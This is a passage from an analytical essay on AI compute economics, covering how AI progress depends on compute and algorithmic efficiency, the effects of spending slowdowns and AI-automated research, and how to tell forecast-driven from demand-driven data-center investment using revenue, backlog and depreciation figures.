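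The size of final training runs can be a misleading guide to research spending, because one can fall while the other rises. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion a year. Additional money can go to more experiments instead of bigger models. Those experiments can also help competitors, because a company that learns which ones worked may be able to skip most of them.

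### What the high prices pay for

High prices also give suppliers a reason to expand. Lee and Greenbaum expect memory prices to ease as makers add capacity and waste fewer chips in production. Prices eased this way after earlier shortages. Advance payments can help fund the new capacity. The price response in the second table is therefore larger over five years than over one. Money that mostly raises prices in 2026 may help buy a lot of compute in 2030.

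It also helps that buildings and power plants outlast chips. A company that has already paid for them can spend nearly all of its next $100 on equipment, rather than $59, and so buy about 1.7 times as many chips. Lee and Greenbaum assume that existing sites will meet 30% of the need for data-center space in 2031, up from 15% in 2026. But they warn that some data centers designed less than two years ago may not have enough power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

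The gain may come too late for people with short timelines. Suppose a lab spends $300 million a year on compute that would normally cost $100 million a unit, so it gets three units. A boom raises the price to $150 million for two years, and then new factories bring it down to $80 million. The lab gets two units a year during the shortage and 3.75 a year afterward. By the end of the second year it is two units behind, and it needs almost three more years to catch up. The boom therefore gives this lab more compute in total if AGI takes ten years, but less if AGI takes three.

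Suppliers will also add capacity only if they expect the orders to last. A memory maker that expects the boom to end before a new factory could open will raise prices instead of building one.

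## How much does AI progress depend on capital spending?

AI developers can improve a model by training it with more compute or by finding methods that use compute more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a given capability takes less compute to reach. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a lab trains this year's model with five times as much compute as last year's, using methods that are six times as efficient, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

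Capital spending pays for AI compute. It may also help produce new AI methods, because researchers find and test many of them by running experiments on the same chips.

### If better methods come from experiments

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that all better methods come from experiments, and derive how a compute slowdown would affect AI progress. They measure progress by an AI agent's time horizon, which is the time a person needs for software tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

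In their model, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency. The horizon depends on effective training compute:

Y = F(A × C).

Efficiency improves at a speed that depends on experiments and on how good the methods already are:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much additional experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve.

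Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, efficiency growth speeds up until A^β grows as fast as E^λ. From then on, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues expect this adjustment to have a half-life of months because compute is growing so quickly.

Effective compute grows at the rate of C plus the rate of A. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

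growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. These growth rates are logarithmic, so half of a fourfold yearly increase is a twofold increase. As long as γ stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, the formula then gives a horizon that doubles every 6.8 months, close to what METR observed. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

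Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves out researchers' labor. In an appendix, they include it, giving labor two-thirds of the weight in discovery and assuming that OpenAI's staff keeps growing by 60% a year. Halving compute growth then cuts progress by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. The difference is small because compute still contributes to both training and experiments, and it has been growing much faster than the staff.

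### What the Llama and Qwen data test

The result depends on γ being constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is, because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family come in several sizes but share nearly the same training methods, so C varies while A stays fixed. If γ is constant, the horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families.

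Most of the 30 data points were horizons that Whitfill and colleagues inferred from benchmark scores. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which was too little for the biggest one. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949. A curve with diminishing returns fitted better still, at 0.972.

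The step from effective compute to task length looks sound over about four orders of magnitude, at least in two families. But the dispute is mostly about the step from experiments to better methods. The test holds methods fixed, so it provides no evidence on that step, which remains an assumption.

### The projected delays, and 2026

To get dates from the model, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

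| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| Week-long tasks at 50% reliability, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and it applies only if AI does not start to drive AI research.

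Progress in 2026 has been faster than even the no-slowdown projection. Anthropic reports that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Counting from the middle of 2026, those doublings would take until mid-2028 at seven months each, or until the second half of 2027 at the four-month rate METR saw in 2024. Agents would then be able to complete month-long tasks before OpenAI's projected slowdown had much effect, and the four-year delay would affect longer tasks instead.

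The delay still matters at 80% reliability. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, puts the best public models at a little over an hour at that reliability, which leaves about seven doublings to go. The essay also suggests that the score increasingly reflects niche tasks, so models may complete useful long projects sooner than the score implies.

The faster progress also gives some reason to doubt the model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds an acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The data best fit a trend two to three times as fast for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those three measures draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. If progress sped up without a matching increase in compute growth, the steady relationship that Whitfill and colleagues rely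 on held only for a while.

The slowdown in compute growth that the model was built to study hasn't happened yet, so evidence from 2026 can't confirm or refute the prediction that progress would slow with it. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both rates include the cost of serving customers, so they are a poor measure of research compute alone.

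### How fast methods are improving

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks. Within three families of Llama models, they measured how much the capability score rises when only training compute increases. They then estimated how much better newer frontier models are than their compute alone would predict.

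The score rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At fixed compute, frontier scores have been rising by about 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore raise scores as much each year as multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. Frontier capability overall rose by about 0.55 a year, so methods account for a little over half of the progress.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on that first slope. Llama 2 implies a fourfold gain each year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a more direct approach, training small models on combinations of public recipes and public text from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two multiply,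 the combined gain is about 1.9-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models by capability | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the most efficient methods | 9 times | 3–40 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5 times | 1.9–37 |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models | 1.9 times | – |

Patel and Han's figure is probably low for frontier models because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Their models were also tiny, and some methods help much more in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that saves 10% in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If a lab finds such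 a method and then enlarges its runs, much of the measured gain in "algorithms" comes from the larger runs.

The size of efficiency gains affects how much AI progress can be attributed to spending. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues note that an earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain in language models between 2012 and 2023. A later critique cut that estimate by about a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly gain from about 2.5-fold to twofold. In their own experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that several improvements together can yield less than the product of their separate effects.

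Davidson thinks the distortion is small, because he guesses that labs measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. Even a year between measurements would not necessarily distort the result much. For example, if a new model used 3 units of compute and last year's methods would have needed 10 to match it, the measured gain would be 3.3 times. Testing the new methods at last year's scale of 1 unit might show a gain of 2.5 times. About three-quarters of the measured improvement, on a logarithmic scale, would then have occurred without a larger run. Davidson asks labs to publish both gains, which could resolve the question.

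### Kaplan's disclosure

The strongest evidence so far that methods matter more than the size of training runs came from Anthropic on December 4, 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) adds that outside estimates have typically been too high and that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities.

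Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so all of them together could complete 10^26 operations in about two and a half days.

Kaplan's other figures support the same conclusion. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them and scored 137. Reinforcement learning produced larger gains than better pretraining alone.

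Compute still matters, and Kaplan writes that it remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because most research compute goes to work other than final training runs. A lab that spends heavily on experiments may need less compute for the run that follows. In Whitfill and colleagues' terms, the disclosure lowers the importance of C but leaves open how much A depends on E.

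The limit also has gaps. The word "most" leaves room for larger runs, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, thinks Anthropic's biggest models probably used more. The limit includes reinforcement learning but not the compute a model uses when it works on a task. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some recent models keep improving when they get far more compute per task than they had in training. For such models, new data centers raise the best available performance even if nobody trains a new model.

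### How much a slowdown would cost

If compute grows fivefold a year, the high end of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for frontier training runs, and efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold. If compute's logarithmic growth were halved, compute would instead grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.24, a year.

If methods improve regardless of compute, effective compute still grows 13.4-fold a year (2.24 × 6), and progress continues at log(13.4)/log(30), or 76%, of its former pace. If efficiency growth depends entirely on compute, it also halves on a log scale, from 6-fold to √6-fold, or 2.45-fold, a year. Effective compute then grows 5.5-fold a year, and progress continues at 50% of its former pace.

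The upper figure depends little on the disputed efficiency estimate. It would be 72% if efficiency improved 3.5-fold a year and 79% if it improved ninefold. Uncertainty about whether compute drives the methods matters more.

The truth is probably between the two cases, since progress depends on researchers' ideas as well as on chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Applying those weights to the example, with research staff growing 60% a year, gives 57%. This is much closer to 50% than to 76%, even though labor has the larger weight, because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

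Compute is a fairly strong link in the feedback loop. A 10% cut in its growth rate would slow progress by about 5% if methods advance independently of compute, and by 10% if they depend on it completely.

### Spending less, growing more slowly and stopping

A cut in spending can mean several things, with very different effects. The table uses the same fivefold and sixfold growth rates.

| Change | If methods improve regardless | If methods depend on compute |
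|---|---|---|
| Compute falls by half once, then grows as before | Progress about 2.4 months behind | Progress about 5.2 months behind |
| Compute grows half as fast | 76% of the old pace | 50% of the old pace |
| Compute stops growing | 53% of the old pace | Pace gradually falls toward zero |

A one-time cut in compute delays a lab only briefly if growth resumes. When compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles every 5.2 months, so a lab that loses half its chips has as much compute as it had 5.2 months earlier. Its research would still slow immediately. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so halving the compute would slow research by 29%. With Tadepalli's exponent, the slowdown would be 27%. Gan's exponent is an assumption for a scenario rather than a measurement.

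The longer slower growth lasts, the further it sets a lab back. After three years at half the old growth rate, a lab would have made 1.5 to 2.3 years' worth of progress.

If compute stops growing, researchers can keep running experiments on the chips they already own, although each new idea is harder to find than the last. If the speed of discovery is proportional to experimental compute (λ = 1), the growth rate of efficiency would halve in about seven months and fall to a quarter of its initial level in just under two years. Progress would stop altogether only if the labs switched off their research chips or could no longer afford to run them.

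Even a level budget slows the growth of compute. Suppose a company buys 100 units of compute in a year, going from 50 to 150. If it buys another 100 every year, its compute grows by 67% in the next year, then 40%, then 29%. Cheaper chips would reduce the slowdown, but to keep compute growing at a constant rate, the company would have to raise its budget every year unless chip prices fell fast enough to offset the larger purchases.

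If a lab pauses capability research for a year but keeps building and quadruples its compute, as in Gan's scenario, it can later do the research it had originally planned with an eighth of its chips instead of half. Every milestone still arrives a year late, but the lab has far more compute left for other work.

### When AI does the research

All these estimates assume that research labor grows about as fast as it has in the past. AI agents that write code, run experiments and propose ideas would break that assumption. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists such agents among the ways progress could accelerate dramatically by 2030.

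There are signs that AI has begun to accelerate AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that the assessment found the pace of capability progress had doubled in a year, while staff informally reported that AI made them up to twelve times as productive.

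Tadepalli writes that METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. He objects that when a company's researchers become more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has good reason to give them more chips. Using his formula, he attributes only 44 of the 80 percentage points to AI and the other 36 to the additional research compute. This assumes that Anthropic could get more research compute without its cost per unit rising, which is doubtful because the company paid high prices for short-term capacity that year. The more steeply the cost rose, the less compute the company would have added, and the larger AI's share of the acceleration would be.

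What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well additional labor can make up for scarce compute. At zero, research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one replaces the other. The table uses Tadepalli's weights and a hypothetical tenfold increase in research labor from AI.

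| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with ten times the labor and the same compute | Gain from doubling compute before AI helps | Gain from doubling compute afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 29% | 80% |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 41% | 18% |

With an elasticity of 2, AI researchers make the existing chips nearly five times as productive, and doubling the chips afterward adds only 18% to the speed of research. A slowdown in spending would then matter less than it does today. With an elasticity of 0.5, research barely doubles in speed before a shortage of chips holds it back. Doubling the compute then speeds up research by almost three times as much, in percentage terms, as it did before AI did any of the research.

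Measurements don't yet show which case is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using limited data on labs' wages and research compute. In their baseline model, labor and compute are strong substitutes. When they account for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimate drops to about zero. Anthropic's experience is at least compatible with a low value. With compute fixed, a twelvefold rise in labor would make research about twice as fast if the elasticity were 0.5, and almost four times as fast if it were 1. But the staff reports were informal and Anthropic's compute was growing too, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

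Researchers may also find ways to need less compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists better extrapolation from small experiments, experiments that use less compute, and advances that require no experiments. According to Tadepalli, METR foresaw no significant shortage of experiment compute at Anthropic over the next twelve months. Tadepalli replies that this is true because Anthropic can buy more, in which case the acceleration would depend on continued spending.

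Better methods also improve the AI researchers themselves, which creates a further feedback. Whitfill and colleagues' appendix gives labor a weight of 0.67 in discovery and puts λ/β at 0.95. Suppose AI does all the research labor, and a 1% gain in efficiency makes it 1% more productive. That gain eventually leads to another of 0.64% (0.67 × 0.95), then one of 0.41%, and so on. Including the first, the gains add up to about 2.75 times the original. On a fixed stock of chips, progress would be faster than without AI researchers but would still fade.

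If λ/β were above about 1.5, each round would be larger than the last, and progress could speed up with no new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion, and its early stages would depend little on capital spending. Existing estimates may overstate the chance of one because they come from years when growing compute made new methods look better. It is also unclear whether methods that make training more efficient make AI better at research to the same degree. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models another limit, the research tasks that AI cannot yet do, which hold back the whole process until AI becomes capable enough to take them over.

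Below the threshold, automation could make progress more dependent on new chips. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so more chips provide more labor as well as more experiments. With the same numbers, efficiency would eventually grow about 2.6 times as fast as compute in logarithmic terms, compared with 0.95 times when compute and human staff grow together. Progress would be much faster, but again proportional to the growth of compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* reports that Anthropic similarly expects available compute to almost entirely determine the pace of progress once models can fully improve themselves.

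## How can forecast-driven investment be told from demand-driven investment?

A cloud company's sales figures don't show whether a lab paid for its compute with customers' money or with money from investors who expect AGI. To tell the two kinds of investment apart, an outsider has to trace the order back to whoever ultimately pays for it and ask what has to happen for the spending to be worthwhile.

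### One order, traced back

Anthropic's $121.3 billion contract with Google's cloud business comes to about $17 billion a year. So far its customers have paid it enough to cover such bills. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended prospectus, puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion and compute costs at $18.8 billion. Operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so investors have paid for very little of the compute it has used.

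Their money probably still helped Anthropic get the contract, since a supplier has little reason to accept such a large commitment from a company without cash. Few of the customers who would pay for the compute in 2032 have signed an agreement.

Tracing the source of a lab's revenue can also require looking at who funds its customers. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in those nine months. If one of them is a startup that relies on venture capital, its payments to Anthropic still come from investors.

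OpenAI's spending can be traced to investors in fewer steps. OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its operating loss rose to $10.9 billion, according to 观点新媒体's *OpenAI第三季度收入增至100亿美元 运营亏损升至109亿美元* (2026). Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, and customers covered 48% of them. If OpenAI paid Oracle $1 billion from the same mix of funds, about $480 million came from customers and $520 million from investors. This split is approximate because some of the costs may be pay in shares instead of cash.

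Investment that customers pay for can still be driven by forecasts of future AI. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest paid for research that earns money only if it leads to better models. Customers therefore financed a good deal of forecast-driven spending.

If AI stopped improving, Anthropic could use its research chips to serve customers. Paid usage would have to triple to keep them all busy. That would take about three quarters at the third quarter's growth rate of 47%, but probably much longer without new models to attract buyers.

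### Eight indirect signs

Outsiders can rarely follow an order this far. They can look instead at eight indicators.

| Indicator | Measure | If present demand drives the investment | If forecasts drive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user revenue | Yearly AI sales ÷ yearly cost of the equipment | Around 1 or higher | Well below 1 for years |
| Use of capacity | Hours in use ÷ hours available | High, mostly for paying users | High but mostly for research, or low |
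| Rents for older chips | Rent ÷ running cost | Well above 1 even when new chips are plentiful | Close to 1 once labs stop bidding |
| Concentration of orders | Largest customers' share of the backlog | Many buyers in many industries | A few labs |
| Contract terms | Sales under contract ÷ compute payments due in the same period | Close to 1, or steady usage | Far below 1, with usage that could vanish |
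| Supplier funding | A supplier's investment in a customer ÷ that customer's purchases | Small | Large |
| Chip life | Years to recover the cost ÷ years of useful life | Well below 1 at ordinary rents | Close to 1, or above it unless rents rise |
| Response to news | Change in budget after a surprise | Follows sales | Follows advances in AI capability |

### How much revenue would be enough?

Wang and Chen give a simple condition for AI infrastructure to pay for itself:

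AI revenue ≥ S/L + M + rK.

S is what the owner spent on it, L is its useful life, M is the yearly running cost, K is the capital invested and r is the return investors require.

By Wachter and Wachter's figures, 25% of AI capital wears out each year and the required return is 15%. The five hyperscalers must therefore earn about $667 billion a year after paying for power and staff, which is 40% of the $1.67 trillion of AI capital they want.

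Goldman Sachs's figure is less than half as large. 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026) reports that Goldman's Ryan Hammond put break-even at about $300 billion of AI revenue a year. 赵's *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？* describes a more detailed Goldman study, led by Eric Sheridan, with a similar estimate. It covers $1.73 trillion of spending by the five hyperscalers and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027. The firms would need about $920 billion of revenue over 2028–30, or about $307 billion a year, to cover their costs without earning a return.

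Goldman spreads the cost of chips and other equipment, 70% of the total, over five years, and the cost of land and buildings over 15. That gives depreciation of $276 billion a year. At Goldman's price of $42 billion per gigawatt, the total investment buys about 41 gigawatts, which cost roughly $34 billion a year to run. Depreciation and running costs together come to $310 billion a year, close to Goldman's own result.

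| Step from Goldman's figure to the higher one | Change | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed with no return | – | $310 billion |
| Leave out running costs | −$34 billion | $276 billion |
| Let capital wear out at 25% a year instead of about 16% | +$141 billion | $417 billion |
| Add a 15% return | +$250 billion | $667 billion |

The two calculations cover nearly the same amount of capital, so most of the gap comes from the return investors require, and the rest comes from faster depreciation. Neither figure depends on when AGI arrives.

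Goldman's main case, which it describes as a 15% return, requires $1.42 trillion over the three years, or about $473 billion a year. That description is generous because Goldman calculates the 15% on average yearly spending of $863 billion, which gives an after-tax profit of $129.5 billion. That profit is only 7.5% of the total spending of $1.73 trillion. Owners will have written off part of the equipment by 2028–30, and the return on its average remaining value, roughly $1.1 trillion, would be about 12%.

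The next table uses Goldman's $1.73 trillion and its running costs, but calculates the pre-tax return on the full original cost. Amounts are the revenue needed each year.

| Life of the chips | No return | 8% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $473 billion | $611 billion | $732 billion |
| 5 years | $311 billion | $450 billion | $571 billion |
| 6 years | $271 billion | $409 billion | $530 billion |

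Reasonable people could defend most of these cells, and the highest figure is 2.7 times the lowest. An analyst can therefore choose a figure that favors the conclusion that demand covers the buildout, or one that favors the opposite conclusion.

The $667 billion may be too low. Wachter and Wachter's calculation assumes the firms reached their desired capital all at once in 2024, which gives that capital several years to wear out. But the firms are doing most of their buying in 2026 and 2027. If 25% of their capital wears out each year, their actual and forecast spending would leave them with about $2.16 trillion of it at the end of 2027. The same 40% charge would then be about $865 billion.

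The revenue target also rises as long as the firms keep building. Goldman expects a further $4.14 trillion of spending in 2028–30. 赵 calculates that, at the same ratio of revenue to spending, this would eventually require another $3.4 trillion of revenue. The research firm Gartner estimates that AI data-center owners in general need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to earn 12%, as reported in Ma (2026), *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*. Gartner's estimate includes financing costs.

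### How much revenue there is

Anthropic's filing shows third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. Together with OpenAI's $10 billion, that is an annual rate of about $108 billion. It is fairer to compare this revenue with what the firms building data centers had already built than with the data centers that will open in 2027. Goldman estimates that those firms spent $633 billion in 2023–25. On its assumptions about how long the equipment lasts and what it costs to run, that equipment must bring in about $114 billion a year in revenue to break even, before any return on the investment.

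So the two labs' sales nearly match the bare cost of the earlier buildout. Those sales are only a rough measure of what the chips' owners earn from AI. The labs don't pass all their revenue on to the owners; Anthropic's compute bill, for example, was 58% of its third-quarter revenue. But the owners also earn AI revenue that doesn't appear in the labs' accounts, by selling AI services to other companies and, at Meta and Google, by using AI to sell more advertising. Wang and Chen list measuring AI revenue as an unsolved problem, because public companies bundle it with their cloud and software revenue.

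To cover the costs of the 2026–27 spending, sales would have to grow 44% a year, from $108 billion to $311 billion by the middle of 2029. Earning 15% on the full cost would require growth of 78% a year. Revenue at the three largest cloud businesses was growing by more than 45% in the second quarter of 2026. The lower target therefore requires no acceleration, but the higher one would require several more years of exceptional growth.

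The labs have been growing much faster than that, but unevenly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell to 47% from 144% in the previous quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Two flat months could be noise, but they show how misleading it can be to project the last jump in an annualized figure forward.

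Most of OpenAI's revenue growth comes from businesses. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that business sales doubled in the third quarter and consumer sales rose 20%, leaving each at half of revenue (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). With revenue expected to reach $10 billion, this implies that business sales rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, which is three quarters of the company's growth. OpenAI also had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million subscribers.

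More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the past year, and they supplied 74% of its revenue. Rijo adds that about 250 of them had each spent over $10 million. Customers Anthropic had a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much.

These are far more than trial purchases. But Wang and Chen cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which many companies used AI but struggled to get beyond pilot projects, and a 2026 PwC study in which the gains went mainly to firms that already had good data and skilled staff. Both studies predate the latest sales figures. 张 reports in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？* that by September Goldman saw companies moving from experiments to regular use and trying to get more out of each unit of AI they bought. Getting more out of each unit makes AI more worthwhile for customers but may slow the growth of their spending on it.

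Even the ninefold rise does not isolate demand for *present* AI, because the models improved a great deal during that year. A better measure would be how fast spending grows among customers who stay with an old model after a new one comes out, a figure the labs know but don't publish.

### Busy chips and old chips

Oracle's 97.9% utilization rules out a large stock of idle equipment at the company, but it doesn't show what the chips are used for. Suppose a company rents out 98,000 of its 100,000 chips, 58,000 of them to a lab and the rest to ordinary businesses. If the lab uses a third of its chips to serve customers, about 59,000 chips are working for paying users. The company would truthfully report 98% utilization, but present paid usage could support only about 59% of its chips.

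Utilization is also better evidence of the shortage than of how much the next data center will be used. Goldman assumes that new equipment will be 60% utilized in 2028, 80% in 2029 and 85% in 2030. If utilization stayed at 60%, each hour of paid work would have to earn a third more than at 80% to bring in the same revenue.

Rents for older chips are more informative because labs want the newest chips for frontier training, while older ones tend to be used for more routine work. An owner should keep an old chip running as long as its rent exceeds its running cost. On Goldman's figures, that cost is about 34 cents an hour at 3.6 kilowatts per chip, and less for an older chip that draws less power. Oracle got higher prices when customers renewed contracts for old chips, which suggests that rents are far above running costs.

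Forecasts can still push these rents up indirectly. If labs use investors' money to buy all the new chips, banks and software companies have to bid for the old ones. The test will be more reliable when new chips are easy to get. Goldman doesn't expect present conditions to last, since current compute prices are well above its long-run assumption, as 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026) reports.

According to 赵, Morgan Stanley assumes that a gigawatt of rented chips brings in about $22.9 billion a year, while Goldman's main case requires only $11.6 billion. If both are right, rents could fall by almost half and the owners would still reach Goldman's target. But neither bank is disinterested. Goldman recommends buying shares in all six companies it studied, and Rijo reports that Goldman and Morgan Stanley led the group of banks selling Anthropic's shares.

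How long a chip lasts matters about as much as what it earns. Amazon told investors that its servers and networking equipment break even after about three years and last five or six, according to 张. If a server returns a third of its cost each year, its annualized rate of return depends entirely on how long it keeps working.

| Useful life | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 0% |
| 4 years | 13% |
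| 5 years | 20% |
| 6 years | 24% |

Nvidia releases new chips every year, and some skeptics conclude that a chip's useful life is really closer to three years. The Oracle renewals are evidence against this, at least while chips are scarce. A chip can also keep running after its output is worth less than the electricity it uses, so the useful life in a company's accounts may differ from the chip's economic life.

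Amazon's three-year payback figure helps classify investment because a builder with signed rental contracts for the first three years can recover its money without relying on a forecast of AI in 2031. Its profit comes afterward and depends on what the old chips will be worth. SpaceX claims a payback of about one year on its AI computing equipment. A payback that fast would justify the investment under almost any forecast, but it is likely only during a severe shortage.

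### Orders that look firmer than they are

At the end of June 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a combined backlog (the value of contracts signed but not yet fulfilled) of about $1.69 trillion, 152% more than a year earlier. Goldman treats this backlog as the main reason for confidence. To earn Goldman's target return on their recent spending, the three firms need about $1.0 trillion of revenue in 2028–30. That is only 59% of the backlog, and Goldman assumes no new orders.

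The comparison makes the builders' case look stronger than it is in two ways. First, many of the contracts run well beyond 2030. If the whole backlog were spread evenly over a little more than seven years, like Anthropic's contract with Google, about 41% of it, or roughly $690 billion, would fall in 2028–30. That is well short of $1.0 trillion. New orders could easily fill the gap, but the case would then depend on future demand again.

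The other weakness is the backlog's reliance on two AI labs. Anthropic's minimum orders with the three firms and OpenAI's order with Microsoft together equal about 31% of the backlog. Without these orders, the required revenue would equal 86% of the remaining backlog, up from 59% of the full backlog. The 31% is approximate because Anthropic may have signed some of its contracts after June, and OpenAI also buys from Amazon. 赵 notes that the backlog includes some orders for things other than cloud services, and that the labs' ability to pay depends heavily on continued access to capital markets.

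A backlog concentrated among a few buyers can still be driven by demand rather than forecasts. Anthropic's accounts show that its customers paid for the compute it used, so its orders passed on real demand from thousands of companies. Orders from many customers can also include duplicates. Wang and Chen warn that buyers may order twice during a shortage and cancel when supplies return to normal.

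A lab can sign a fixed compute contract on the strength of a forecast, so what looks like solid demand to the seller may be a forecast whose risk has moved to the buyer. According to Sacra, Anthropic's future revenue under contract had risen to $13.8 billion by the end of September, which was still only 20% of the compute payments due within a year. This is less alarming than it looks, because Anthropic's customers pay by usage and don't have to commit to future spending. The low ratio does mean that Anthropic relies heavily on customers coming back, but it can't be used to predict whether they will.

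Published commitment totals can also be incomplete. The $895.4 billion total in Anthropic's first amendment leaves out an estimated $150–175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

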